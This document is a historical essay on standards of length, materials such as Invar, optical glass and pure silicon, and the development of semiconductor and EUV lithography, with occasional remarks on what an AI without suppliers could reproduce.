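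## Historical record: standards of length and stable materials

A ruling engine under interferometer control can space its grooves evenly without using the metre. A workshop that makes every part of a machine itself hardly needs the metre either, because a fitter can grind each shaft until it turns in its own bearing. The makers need a shared unit when the shaft and the bearing come from different places. Suppose a 50 mm shaft should have 20 µm of clearance. If the shaft-maker's millimetre is 0.1% longer than the bearing-maker's, the shaft will be 50 µm too thick and won't fit. An AI could therefore choose its own units of length, as with screw threads, only if it made all its own parts.

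### Metal yards and metres

In the 1790s the French government defined the metre as a ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. Two astronomers, Delambre and Méchain, spent about six years surveying the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona, and in 1799 instrument makers used the result to make a platinum bar one metre long from end to end. The bar is about 0.2 mm shorter than the definition intended, but this did little harm because people copied the bar rather than measuring the Earth again. Comparisons with the bar were accurate to perhaps 10 µm.

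A fire at the Houses of Parliament ruined Britain's standard yard bar in 1834. An 1824 act had provided for such a loss by relating the yard to the length of a pendulum that beats seconds, but scientists had since found errors in the pendulum measurements, so the committee in charge used surviving copies of the bar instead. The bronze replacement became the legal yard in 1855. Later comparisons with the metre suggested that the bronze was shrinking, by about a millionth of its length in half a century.

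In 1889 the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the assembly of Metre Convention states, replaced the French bar with a new one of platinum and iridium. The metre was now the distance between two fine lines on this bar at the temperature of melting ice. Observers could locate the lines to within 0.1 or 0.2 µm, or one or two parts in ten million. Making and using the bar required microscopes with micrometer eyepieces, good thermometers, and a furnace hot enough to melt the alloy. French chemists had developed such a furnace in the 1850s.

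### Michelson's count of light waves

A metre bar can bend, shrink or burn, but cadmium atoms emit the same red light everywhere. In 1892 and 1893 Michelson, who later built the Chicago ruling engine, counted how many wavelengths of this light fit into the metre. He worked at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which kept the standard metre bar at Sèvres, near Paris.

He could not simply move a mirror along the whole metre and count. There would have been more than three million fringes, and cadmium light forms clear ones only over a distance of 10 centimetres or so. He therefore had nine reference lengths made, each a pair of mirrors on a brass support. The longest was 10 centimetres and each of the others was half as long as the next, so the shortest was

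100 mm / 2⁸ ≈ 0.39 mm.

Michelson counted the fringes in the shortest length directly and found about 1,212. He then placed it beside the second, moved it forward by its own length, and found the small difference between the second and twice the first.

Michelson doubled a length eight times to reach 10 centimetres, and he kept the error from doubling at each step by reading the fraction of a fringe directly. Suppose the comparison of the first two lengths implies that the second contains 2,424.9 fringes, with an error of a tenth or two. If the observer reads a fraction of 0.8 from the fringes themselves, the true figure must be 2,424.8. The comparison has to supply only the whole number, so its error does not carry over to the next length.

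The last stage lacked this protection. Michelson stepped the 10-centimetre length along the metre ten times and set a microscope on the lines of the bar at each end. He got 1,553,163.5 waves to the metre, in air at 15 °C and normal pressure. Benoît, Fabry and Perot repeated the measurement by a different method in 1905 and 1906 and got 1,553,164.13. The two results differ by four parts in ten million, or 0.4 µm in a metre, which is not much more than the uncertainty of the bar. Nobody could show that light was a better standard than the bar while the bar defined the metre.

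### Johansson's gauge blocks

Factories needed a standard they could hold in their hands. In the 1890s Carl Edvard Johansson, an armourer at the Swedish state rifle factory in Eskilstuna, saw that rifle-making required a separate gauge for nearly every dimension, and worked out how to replace hundreds of gauges with a small set of steel blocks. His set had 102 of them:

- 49 blocks from 1.01 to 1.49 mm, in steps of 0.01 mm
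- 49 blocks from 0.5 to 24.5 mm, in steps of 0.5 mm
- four blocks of 25, 50, 75 and 100 mm

The set gives some 20,000 sizes. To make 28.37 mm, for example, a toolmaker combines the blocks of 1.37, 2 and 25 mm. This works because the faces are so flat and smooth that two blocks slid together cling to each other, and the film between them is only about 10 nm thick, so the joints add almost nothing to the total length.

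Johansson finished the blocks by lapping, at first on a converted sewing machine at home. Early blocks were accurate to about a micrometre, and later ones to a quarter of that or better. He needed flat lapping plates, a sensitive way to compare two blocks, and at least one length that he could trace to the metre. He could also check the whole set by comparing different combinations of blocks that should add up to the same size.

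Johansson's gauge blocks were accurate enough to expose the difference between the British and American inches. The two differed by about three parts in a million, which is less than 0.1 µm in an inch but 3 µm in a metre. Johansson made his inch blocks to a compromise of exactly 25.4 mm, and the English-speaking countries agreed on the same figure in 1959.

Johansson kept his lapping method secret, and during the First World War American arms factories could not obtain enough of his blocks. William Hoke, an American engineer, offered the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) another method. He lapped a batch of blocks at once between two flat plates and repeatedly swapped their positions so that they all came out equally thick. The bureau was producing blocks comparable to Johansson's before the end of 1918. Hoke knew from the start that such blocks were possible and what they had to do. An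 AI cut off from a supplier of precision equipment would be in roughly the same position.

### From krypton to the speed of light

Nuclear research in the 1940s made separated isotopes available, which led to purer lamps like the mercury one on Harrison's ruling engine. In 1960 the CGPM redefined the metre as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of an orange line of krypton-86. A laboratory could reproduce this length to about 4 nm in a metre with a lamp cooled to about −210 °C.

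Theodore Maiman had demonstrated the first laser five months earlier. Laser light is far purer than krypton's, and by 1972 a group at NBS had measured both the frequency *f* and the wavelength *λ* of one laser. Multiplying the two gives the speed of light:

*c* = *fλ*.

The group measured the speed of light as 299,792,456 metres per second, with an uncertainty of about 1.1 metres per second, or nearly four parts in a billion. Almost all of that uncertainty came from the krypton standard, so a better laser would hardly have reduced it. In 1983 the CGPM therefore fixed the speed of light at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second and defined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The CGPM reworded this definition in 2019, along with those of the other base units, but the length stayed the same.

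| Year | What defined the metre | Uncertainty in one metre | Tools that had to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Ends of a platinum bar | About 10 µm | Surveying instruments, mechanical comparators |
| 1889 | Lines on a platinum-iridium bar | 0.1–0.2 µm | Micrometer microscopes, a furnace for platinum |
| 1960 | Wavelength of krypton-86 light | 4 nm | Interferometers, isotope separation |
| 1983 | Speed of light | About 0.1 nm at first, 0.02 nm with later lasers | Atomic clocks, stabilised lasers, ways to measure the frequency of light |

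### From the definition to the bench

To calibrate a gauge block, a national laboratory now uses an atomic clock to measure the frequency of a red laser locked to a transition in iodine vapour. Dividing the speed of light by this frequency gives a wavelength of 632.9912 nm, with an uncertainty of about two parts in 100 billion. The laboratory then uses the laser in an interferometer to measure the block. For a 100 mm steel block, the uncertainty is typically about 30 nm. This is proportionally 15,000 times larger than the uncertainty in the wavelength, because of the block's temperature, the state of its surfaces and the air the light passes through.

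A calibration laboratory compares a reference block with a customer's block by touching both with a sensitive probe, which raises the uncertainty to perhaps 0.1 µm. A machinist then uses the customer's block to set a micrometer and measures a part to within two or three micrometres. Nearly all the accuracy of the metre's definition has been lost by this stage, so a better definition would not improve the part. The workshop would gain more from controlling its temperature.

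### The silicon lattice as a ruler

A wavelength of light is a coarse unit at the scale of chips. In an interferometer with a red laser, one fringe corresponds to about 316 nm of mirror movement, so the observer has to divide each fringe into hundreds or thousands of parts. Small distortions in the fringes then cause errors of about a nanometre.

Silicon crystals provide a finer scale, with one set of atomic planes spaced 0.1920156 nm apart, a distance known to about two parts in a hundred million. Ulrich Bonse and Michael Hart built the first X-ray interferometer, the instrument that reads this scale, in 1965. They cut three thin parallel blades from one crystal. The first blade splits an X-ray beam, the second bends the two halves back towards each other, and the third combines them. If the third blade moves sideways by one plane spacing, the X-rays behind it go from bright to dark and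 back to bright. About 1,648 of these cycles fit into one fringe of the red laser, so the crystal can show where the laser's fringes are distorted.

A crystal can also calibrate a microscope directly. An atomic-force microscope scans a surface with a fine tip, and a silicon surface cut along the right planes has steps one atomic layer high, about 0.31 nm. In 2019 the international committee for length accepted the silicon lattice as a secondary way to realise the metre at the nanometre scale. Temperature still matters because the lattice spacing changes by 2.6 parts per million per degree. A laboratory has to know the crystal's temperature to better than a hundredth of a degree to make full use of the known spacing.

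### The second and the decision of 2026

Since 1983 the metre has been defined in terms of the second, whose own definition now limits measurement as the metre's did before 1983. The second was defined as a fraction of the day until 1960 and a fraction of the year until 1967, according to the slides of *Roadmap towards a redefinition of the SI second*. Since then it has been defined as 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwaves that caesium atoms absorb and emit. The best caesium clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁶. Newer clocks use visible light, which for strontium oscillates nearly 47,000 times faster and so divides time more finely. They reach one part in 10¹⁸, but nobody can state their frequencies in hertz that accurately, because caesium defines the hertz.

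The CGPM's *Resolution 5* (2022) asked for proposals by 2026 on which atom to use in a new definition of the second, with the definition to follow in 2030. The specialists missed the 2026 date. According to the minutes in BIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting*, Noël Dimarcq, who chairs the advisory committee on time and frequency, explained in June 2025 that they disagreed over whether to base the second on a single kind of atom or on an average over several, and that those who preferred a single kind had not agreed which.

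The conference met at Versailles in October 2026. It abolished the leap second from 20 May 2027 and discussed the future redefinition of the second, according to 罗's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (2026). It did not choose a new definition, so caesium remains the standard. The draft resolution kept 2030 as the target for the redefinition, according to Dimarcq's summary for *Special Session*.

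Better clocks have created a case for a better standard, but not an urgent one. Dimarcq told the 2025 meeting that users had no pressing need for a new second. They did need an end to leap seconds, because the Earth's recent rotation had made it possible that a second would have to be removed, and tests had found that most commercial equipment could not handle that. The conference acted on leap seconds first because they were about to cause failures.

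Some of the remaining work is technical. *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* lists comparing distant clocks and knowing the Earth's gravity among the challenges. A clock runs faster the higher it stands, by a fraction *gh*/*c*² for a height *h*, or about one part in 10¹⁸ per centimetre. Laboratories comparing their best clocks must therefore know the difference in height between them to about a centimetre. Comparison campaigns were under way in 2025, according to BIPM's *Latest Updates from 2025 CCTF Meeting* (2025). A strontium clock in Paris also helped to calibrate international atomic time for a year, with an uncertainty of about two parts in 10¹⁶. Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) calls this a major step towards redefinition.

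Redefining the second would hardly affect the manufacture of instruments. The metre and the second share one maintained list of recommended frequencies and wavelengths, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) notes, but the lasers on that list are already thousands of times more accurate than a gauge block.

### Heat, and the discovery of Invar

A standard bar is only as stable as its material. If a bar of length *L* warms by Δ*T*, it grows by

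Δ*L* = *αL*Δ*T*,

where *α* is the material's coefficient of expansion. For steel *α* is about 11.5 millionths per degree, so a one-metre bar that warms by one degree grows by 11.5 µm. The table compares it with other materials, and adds the change in temperature that would lengthen the bar by 25 nm, the tolerance of a diffraction grating.

| Material | Growth of a one-metre bar per °C | Temperature change for 25 nm |
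|---|---|---|
| Steel | 11.5 µm | 0.002 °C |
| Platinum-iridium | 8.7 µm | 0.003 °C |
| Invar | About 1.2 µm | 0.02 °C |
| Low-expansion glass-ceramic | Up to 0.02 µm | More than 1 °C |

A gauge that expands at the same rate as the part it measures can be better than one that expands less. If a steel gauge and a steel part are both five degrees too warm, they grow in the same proportion and the comparison stays accurate. With an Invar gauge at the same temperature, a 100 mm steel part would seem about 5 µm too long. This is why most gauge blocks are steel, and why engineers agreed in 1931 to state all dimensions at 20 °C.

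Charles-Édouard Guillaume, a Swiss physicist at BIPM, was looking for a cheaper material than platinum-iridium for standard bars. He tried pure nickel in 1891, but could not get a metre-long bar without defects. In 1895 his colleague Benoît measured a steel with 22 per cent nickel and some chromium and found that it expanded almost as much as brass, and far more than iron or nickel. A year later Guillaume came across a bar with 30 per cent nickel that expanded a third less than platinum.

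No theory of the time could explain why an alloy behaved so unlike its ingredients. Guillaume therefore asked the steelworks at Imphy in central France for a series of alloys, measured them one by one, and found that expansion was lowest at about 36 per cent nickel. He named this alloy Invar, from "invariable", and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1920.

Surveyors and clockmakers quickly adopted Invar, but it disappointed as a primary standard because it slowly changes length even at constant temperature, often by about a millionth a year. Guillaume could discover this only by remeasuring the same bars over many years.

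Iron, nickel and furnaces had been available for decades. The measuring equipment at Sèvres was newer, and nobody would have noticed the anomaly so clearly without it, but the rest of the work was a search that needed no other new equipment.

Glass-ceramics followed in the 1960s. They contain tiny crystals that shrink as they warm, set in glass that expands. The maker adjusts the proportions until the two effects nearly cancel. Astronomers ordered the first large pieces for telescope mirrors, and EUV machines need similar materials for their mirrors.

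### Optical glass

Eighteenth-century opticians knew how to make a telescope lens that brought two colours to the same focus, by combining a lens of crown glass with one of flint glass, which contains lead. But they could rarely get a good piece of flint more than about 10 centimetres across. Lead oxide is heavy and sinks in the melt, leaving streaks that bend light differently from the surrounding glass. If the refractive index varies by only one part in 100,000 through a lens 24 mm thick, part of the light falls behind by 240 nm, or nearly half a wavelength, even if the surface is polished to a perfect curve.

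Pierre-Louis Guinand, a Swiss craftsman who had worked on clock cases and bells, experimented with flint glass for about twenty years. Around 1805 he began stirring the melt with a rod of fired clay, which mixed the glass without staining it. An optical firm in Bavaria hired him, and he taught the method to the young Joseph von Fraunhofer.

Fraunhofer compared glasses by measuring how strongly each bent light of exactly the same colour, using the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum as fixed marks. He could then calculate a lens before he ground it. His 1824 telescope for the observatory at Dorpat, now Tartu in Estonia, had a lens 24 centimetres across, more than twice the usual size a generation earlier.

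Outsiders found the method hard to reproduce. The Royal Society in London set up a committee to improve British optical glass, and Michael Faraday, one of the best experimenters of the century, spent several years in the late 1820s on the problem. He made some unusual heavy glasses but nothing that manufacturers could use. British makers caught up only after 1848, when Georges Bontemps, who had learned the process from one of Guinand's sons, moved to a glassworks near Birmingham.

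Microscopes met a different limit. Two lenses with powers *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ bring two colours together if

*φ*₁/*V*₁ + *φ*₂/*V*₂ = 0,

where *V* is high for a glass that spreads colours little. Other colours still miss the focus, by an amount proportional to

(*P*₁ − *P*₂)/(*V*₁ − *V*₂),

where *P* describes how a glass distributes its spreading between the red and blue ends of the spectrum. The designer needs two glasses with very different *V* and nearly the same *P*. In the available glasses, *P* changed along with *V*, so no choice of curves could remove the coloured fringes.

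By the 1870s Ernst Abbe, the physicist at Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena, was arguing that further progress in microscopes depended on the glassmakers. The chemist Otto Schott wrote to him in 1879, and the two began melting glasses with boron, phosphorus, barium and other ingredients. They opened a glassworks in 1884, and by 1886 it offered 44 kinds of glass. That year Zeiss sold microscope lenses that brought three colours to one focus with the help of fluorite, a natural crystal. Abbe had known for about ten years what kind of glass he needed, and better grinding or polishing could not have replaced it.

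### High-purity silicon

A transistor depends on impurities that its maker adds on purpose, sometimes only one atom in 50 million. Accidental impurities have to be rarer still. The first transistor, at Bell Laboratories in 1947, used germanium, which melts at 938 °C and is fairly easy to purify. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, and at that temperature it reacts with almost any container.

In the early 1950s William Pfann, also at Bell, developed zone refining. A heater melts a short zone of a solid bar and moves slowly along it. Most impurities dissolve better in the liquid than in the solid, so the moving zone sweeps them towards the far end. If *k* is the ratio of an impurity's concentration in the newly frozen solid to that in the liquid, *n* passes can at best reduce its concentration to *kⁿ* times the original. For iron in silicon, *k* is about a hundred-thousandth and one pass is enough.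 For boron it is about 0.8, and ten passes still leave more than a tenth of the boron.

Chemists therefore had to remove the boron before the silicon became a solid bar. They combined the silicon with chlorine to make a liquid compound, distilled it, and recovered the silicon by letting the vapour decompose on a hot rod. To avoid using a container, others stood the bar upright and let surface tension hold the molten zone in place. The first silicon transistors appeared in 1954. By the end of the decade, William Dash at General Electric could grow crystals free of dislocations, which are faults where a plane of atoms ends.

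Bonse and Hart needed a crystal of dislocation-free silicon for their X-ray interferometer. The atomic planes in its three blades had to line up to within a fraction of their 0.2 nm spacing over several centimetres, and a single dislocation can shift the planes by a whole spacing. X-rays and the necessary cutting tools had been available for decades, so the date of the invention depended mainly on when suitable silicon became available, and the electronics industry had paid for that silicon's development.

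### Which came first

Standards of length mostly followed other developments. Johansson developed his gauge blocks to meet the needs of a rifle factory. The krypton definition of the metre came 67 years after Michelson counted the wavelengths of light in a metre, and the 1983 definition came 23 years after the first laser. In both cases, laboratories were using the better method long before governments agreed to it. An AI with a stabilised laser would not have to wait for governments to agree.

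The case that new materials led to new instruments is stronger, but only for some instruments. Abbe's lenses and the X-ray interferometer could not have been made until the necessary glass and silicon were available, and gratings improved when makers began ruling them on aluminium films instead of speculum. But someone also had to want the material enough to pay for it. Money for pure silicon came from radar and transistor development, and the Prussian government supported Schott's early work. Invar was a cheaper substitute for an existing material, and its main uses were found later.

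As with Michelson's screws, most of the years in these histories went into finding out what to do, which an AI could look up. Physical processes took the rest. Corning cooled the glass disc for Palomar's 200-inch telescope for about ten months in 1935, because glass that cools too fast keeps stresses that later distort it. The safe cooling time also depended on the disc's design, since it rises roughly with the square of the thickness. Corning had cast the disc with a ribbed back, partly to avoid very thick sections.

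## Machines in production today: semiconductor lithography

The electronics industry, which paid for the development of pure silicon, also pays for the most accurate machines in series production, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Several EUV developers have recorded what delayed them and when, so the history of EUV is useful for studying the causes of delay.

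### How a lithography machine prints a chip

A chip has dozens of patterned layers. To make each layer, a factory coats the wafer with photoresist, the light-sensitive coating also used for holographic gratings. A lithography machine then projects a reduced image of a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. A developer dissolves the exposed areas, and the factory etches the wafer through the gaps or fills them. The image covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, so the machine moves the wafer and exposes it again, about a hundred times per wafer. In modern machines, called scanners, the mask and wafer slide past a narrow strip of light during each exposure.

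Most machines project the mask's pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its size, which also shrinks the mask's errors. A line that is 4 nm out of place on the mask is 1 nm out of place on the wafer. Reduction is therefore another way to make a part more accurate than the tool, but it does not reduce errors in the optics or in the stage that carries the wafer.

The optics must bring light from each point of the mask to one point on the wafer, with all the waves in step to within a small fraction of a wavelength. The stage must put each field in its place to about a nanometre while it changes direction several times a second. The wafer's surface must also stay in focus, within a depth of roughly

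*λ*/NA²,

where *λ* is the wavelength and NA the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer. That comes to 124 nm for an EUV machine with an NA of 0.33, and 45 nm for one with an NA of 0.55. A wafer is never that flat, so the machine maps its height and adjusts the stage as it prints.

Overlay depends more on repeatability than on accuracy. If a machine stretches every layer by the same 5 nm, the layers still line up. When different machines print different layers, the machines must also match one another. Tom's Hardware reports a matched overlay of 1.1 nm for an EUV model introduced around 2021.

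### The resolution formula

The width of the finest lines a machine can print, with gaps of equal width between them, is

*R* = *k*₁*λ*/NA.

The numerical aperture is *n* sin *θ*, where *θ* is half the angle of the cone of light and *n* is the refractive index of the medium between the optics and the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air or vacuum. Immersion machines fill the gap with water, which has an index of about 1.44, and reach a numerical aperture of 1.35.

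The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the photoresist and the direction of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The finest pattern comes from two beams that arrive from opposite edges of the cone. As in a holographic grating, they form fringes with a spacing of *λ*/(2NA), and a line is half of that, or *λ*/(4NA).

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | *k*₁ | Finest lines |
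|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early wafer stepper | 365 nm | 0.315 | 0.79 | 910 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.27 | 39 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.33 | 8 nm |
| Proposed successor | 13.5 nm | 0.75 | 0.33 | 6 nm |

The stepper figures come from the University of Maryland's *GCA DSW 4800 Specifications*, and the EUV figures come from *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024). Moving from immersion to EUV made the wavelength fourteen times shorter, but the lines became only three times finer because the aperture also shrank.

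Factories can also print finer patterns than the formula allows by exposing half the lines first and then the other half between them, but this takes many more steps. For the chip generation sold as "7 nm", whose finest lines are about 18 nm wide, Tom's Hardware reports up to 34 patterning steps with 193 nm light and nine with EUV.

### From contact printing to the stepper

The dates below are for first volume use, and the older ones are approximate.

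| Generation | Date | Finest lines in one exposure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact printing | About 1960 | Tens of micrometres at first | The mask is pressed against the wafer |
| Projection | 1973 | A few micrometres | Mirrors project the mask at full size |
| Wafer stepper | 1978 | 1 µm | A lens reduces the pattern and prints one field at a time |
| Deep ultraviolet, 248 nm | Mid-1990s | 250 nm | Lasers replace mercury lamps |
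| Deep ultraviolet, 193 nm | Early 2000s | 90 nm | Shorter wavelength |
| Immersion, 193 nm | About 2007 | 45 nm, later 38 nm | Water under the lens |
| EUV | 2019 | 13 nm | Mirrors, vacuum and a plasma light source |
| High-aperture EUV | 2026 | 8 nm | Larger mirrors |

The wafer stepper came from the David W. Mann Company of Lincoln, Massachusetts, which also built the MKS engine that has been ruling gratings since 1953. In 1961 Mann began selling a photo repeater, a machine for making masks, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Photo Repeater*. The machine reduced an enlarged pattern of one chip tenfold and printed it repeatedly in rows on a photosensitive plate. Jay Last and Robert Noyce had already built a camera on this principle at Fairchild Semiconductor.

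The repeater's moving table derived more from Mann's measuring instruments than from its ruling engines. The museum traces the table to a comparator and a microdensitometer, which measures the darkness of a photographic plate point by point. Mann made such devices for astronomers. GCA, an instrument contractor to the US Air Force and NASA, bought Mann. *The Fab visualizations* dates the purchase to 1959.

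Bill Tobey, a GCA executive, later saw that the repeater could print directly onto wafers. Chip History's *GCA* recounts that he expected finer lines to be the main benefit, but the customer was more interested in the small overlay error. The resulting machine, the 4800, printed lines about five times finer than projection aligners could, but overlay persuaded buyers, according to Chip History. The University of Maryland lists its 4800 as having a Zeiss lens, a stepping precision of 0.04 µm and a production overlay of 0.3 µm.

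GCA's engineers tested the stepper by measuring its own prints. *Testing The Mann Type 4800DSW Wafer Stepper* (Schneider, 1979) describes a target made of verniers, pairs of scales with slightly different spacings. The machine prints one scale beside the other, and the pair of marks that lines up best gives the offset. The engineers used these offsets to calculate the errors of the lens and the stage, including how far the stage's two directions of travel were from perpendicular.

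The ruling engine is therefore connected to the stepper through a company and its engineers. None of these accounts describes a ruling engine making any part of a stepper. Nikon delivered a stepper in the same year as GCA, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Reduction Projection Exposure System (Stepper)*, so the machine did not depend on Mann's people alone. Lenses and controls improved in the seventeen years between the repeater and the stepper, but demand probably mattered too, since older machines printed a whole wafer at once and steppers had to expose it field by field.

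### EUV: the first images

Around 1983, Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT was working on printers that held a mask just above the wafer and shone X-rays through it. The image was the same size as the mask, so errors in the mask were printed at full size, and his group had too much trouble making the masks. He decided to try optics that shrink the image, as he recalls in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2005). Other groups kept working on the older method until about 2000, according to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*.

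Lenses could not be used because every solid absorbs light of such short wavelengths, and ordinary mirrors hardly reflect it head-on. The solution was a mirror with dozens of thin layers of two alternating materials. Each layer reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other if each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022) traces these mirrors to Russian research in the 1970s. In 1985 the American physicist Troy Barbee and his colleagues made one from molybdenum and silicon that reflected nearly as much as theory allowed.

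The mirrors also determined the wavelength. American groups had proposed 4.5 nm and experimented at 36 and 42 nm, but everyone moved to about 13 or 14 nm because mirrors made of molybdenum and silicon reflect best there.

Kinoshita's group printed its first pattern in 1985. When Kinoshita reported it the following year, the audience did not believe he had formed an image with X-rays. According to Naulleau in *EUV Lithography*, the lines were 4 µm wide, far coarser than what factories were already printing. By 1989 the group had reached 0.5 µm, and in 1990 a team at AT&T printed 50 nm features.

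AT&T proved EUV's resolution 29 years before volume production. It used two simple spherical mirrors, which give a sharp image only over a small area, and took its light from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. A chip factory needed a sharp image as large as a chip and had to process more than a hundred wafers an hour. Nat Ceglio, who worked on EUV at Lawrence Livermore, says in Chip History's *Nat Ceglio* that nobody had a solid idea of the difficulty until the mid-1990s.

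### EUV: mirrors, light and masks

Sharp images over a large field required aspheres, mirrors whose curve departs slightly from a sphere. Wood (2016), who had been on the AT&T team, wrote in *EUV Lithography* that making and testing them in the 1980s was "an art not a science". Around 1990 the best aspheres were accurate to about 8 nm, but EUV needed 0.5 nm.

Kinoshita ordered his mirrors from Tinsley, a Californian firm that had made corrective optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. Its engineers told him they could make whatever they could test. Tinsley ground each mirror to within 1 or 2 µm, then alternated between polishing it under computer control and measuring it with an interferometer. The two mirrors it delivered in 1993 were accurate to 1.5 and 1.8 nm.

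Two improvements in testing increased accuracy further. One was a computer-generated hologram, a pattern that shapes the interferometer's light to match the ideal mirror, so that only departures from the ideal show up. With it, accuracy reached 0.5 nm, and by 2000 it was 0.3 nm. The other, by Gary Sommargren at Livermore, removed the need for an accurate reference surface. An interferometer normally compares a mirror with its own reference optics, so errors in those optics limit the result. Sommargren instead used light leaving the end of an optical fibre, which spreads out as an almost perfect sphere.

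The US Department of Energy began funding work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in 1993. Intel and other chipmakers took over in 1997 through a company called EUV LLC, which put $250 million into research at three national laboratories. By the time the programme ended in 2002, Kinoshita judged EUV close to practical use, and in 2005 the industry's roadmap forecast its use in production by 2009.

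The light source held it up for another decade. A factory machine fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Most of that light never reaches the wafer. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 per cent, so after eleven mirrors only

0.7¹¹ ≈ 2 per cent

is left. In 2005 the best sources gave about 10 watts, and Kinoshita put the need at 115 watts for a hundred wafers an hour. He hoped that a more sensitive photoresist would reduce this to about 30 watts.

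Photoresists could not become as sensitive as Kinoshita hoped, because light arrives as separate photons. At a dose of 1 millijoule per square centimetre, which Kinoshita hoped would be enough, a square 13 nm wide receives about 115 photons. This number varies randomly by its square root, about 11 photons or 9 per cent, which makes the edges of the lines ragged. At 40 millijoules, the dose Wood reports for 13 nm lines, the square receives about 4,600 photons and the variation is 1.5 per cent. By 2016 the required power had risen to 250 watts. The machines were available only about 70 per cent of the time, but factories wanted more than 95 per cent.

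The solution was mostly large-scale engineering. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC agreed to put about €1.4 billion into ASML's research, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the American firm developing the source. Flattening the droplet with a weak laser pulse before vaporising it with a strong one helped a great deal, because more of the tin then gives off light. ASML reached 250 watts in 2017. The laser is the most powerful in series production, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, and the whole machine draws more than a megawatt.

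The other obstacle was the mask, which in EUV is itself a layered mirror. A speck buried under the layers prints on every chip. Wood's requirement for 2016 was a blank with no defects larger than 60 nm, and makers still had to repair the remaining defects or shift the pattern so that its dark areas covered them. Dust also landed on the mask, at a rate of about one new particle every twenty times it was loaded. A thin membrane can keep dust out of focus, but the light has to pass through it twice. In 2016 membranes transmitted 85 per cent of the light on each pass, which left 72 per cent after two. Current ones transmit more than 90 per cent per pass.

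Volume production began in 2019, ten years later than Kinoshita's roadmap had predicted, even though the optics, which he called the biggest headache, were largely ready when he wrote.

### How Zeiss makes and measures the mirrors

Zeiss grinds each mirror, polishes it, corrects its shape with an ion beam and adds the reflecting layers. Between these steps it measures shape, roughness and reflectivity, and it repeats the polishing and measuring until the mirror is good enough. The ion beam knocks atoms off the surface, and the longer it stays over one spot, the more it removes. The beam can therefore lower an area by an average of less than one atom's width.

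*High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical error of about 20 picometres (thousandths of a nanometre) for the newest mirrors. A silicon atom is 210 picometres across, according to *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Graeupner, 2021). A bump on a mirror shortens the path of the reflected light by twice the bump's height, so an error of 20 picometres shifts the wave by 40 picometres, or about 1/340 of a wavelength. An error of a nanometre, which would be excellent for an ordinary mirror, would shift it by about a seventh of a wavelength.

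The effect of a surface error depends on its width as well as its height. Broad bumps distort the image and spoil overlay, narrower ones scatter light into areas that should stay dark, and the finest roughness wastes light. Zeiss therefore needs several instruments to control bumps whose widths span a factor of a million. Measurements with one of them, on patches about 5 mm across, gave a roughness of 42 to 61 picometres after polishing, but they covered only sample positions.

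In June 2021 the overall shape of the mirrors was still wrong by up to half a nanometre. A year later the first mirrors met the final specification, as Bihr (2022) reported. Zeiss delivered the first complete projection optics in July 2023.

Stammler (2026) lists what can spoil such measurements, including moving air, sound, vibration, stray light, camera noise and heat from the electronics. The vacuum around Zeiss's 150-ton measuring machine removes moving air and sound. About 2,000 people at Zeiss work on high-aperture EUV, according to its *High-NA-EUV lithography*.

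Accurate mirrors also have to stay in place. Kaumanns and colleagues report that the optics hold each mirror's angle to within 0.1 billionths of a radian. A reflected beam turns by twice the mirror's tilt, so a tilt of that size would move the beam by 0.2 nm a metre away, more than a quarter of the 0.7 nm overlay.

### Chips and gratings inside the machines

Lithography machines contain many parts made by earlier lithography. Computers steer the polishing tools and calculate the holograms used to test the mirrors. Even the 4800 had a computer, which measured the strength of the lamp and set the exposure time. Software now also distorts the pattern on the mask in advance so that it prints correctly, and chipmakers have begun to use AI for this task.

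Each machine needs only chips that already exist, so these dependencies are not circular. Tinsley reached 1.5 nm in 1993 and 0.3 nm in 2000 with the computers of those years, whose chips had features of several hundred nanometers in 1993 and about 180 nm in 2000. An AI cut off from the newest chips could therefore still control the polishing of an EUV mirror. An AI with no industry would first have to make some kind of computer, or find a way to do without one. Nobody has tried to make such mirrors with simpler computers than Tinsley's, so how simple that computer could be is unknown.

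Lithography machines measure the position of their stages with laser interferometers or with encoders that read gratings. An interferometer links the position directly to the metre, but changes in air pressure disturb it, as they do on a ruling engine. An encoder's sensor sits close to its grating, so little air lies between them. *Chapter 4 Metrology system* compares the two methods and notes that encoders covering two directions were less accurate than those covering one.

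The encoder's grating must also be accurate, and manufacturers make it with laser fringes or lithography. The histories of gratings and chips meet again here, because the grating's regular grooves guide the stage, and the stage helps make more regular patterns. A laser can provide an independent check of the grating.

### High-aperture EUV and its proposed successors

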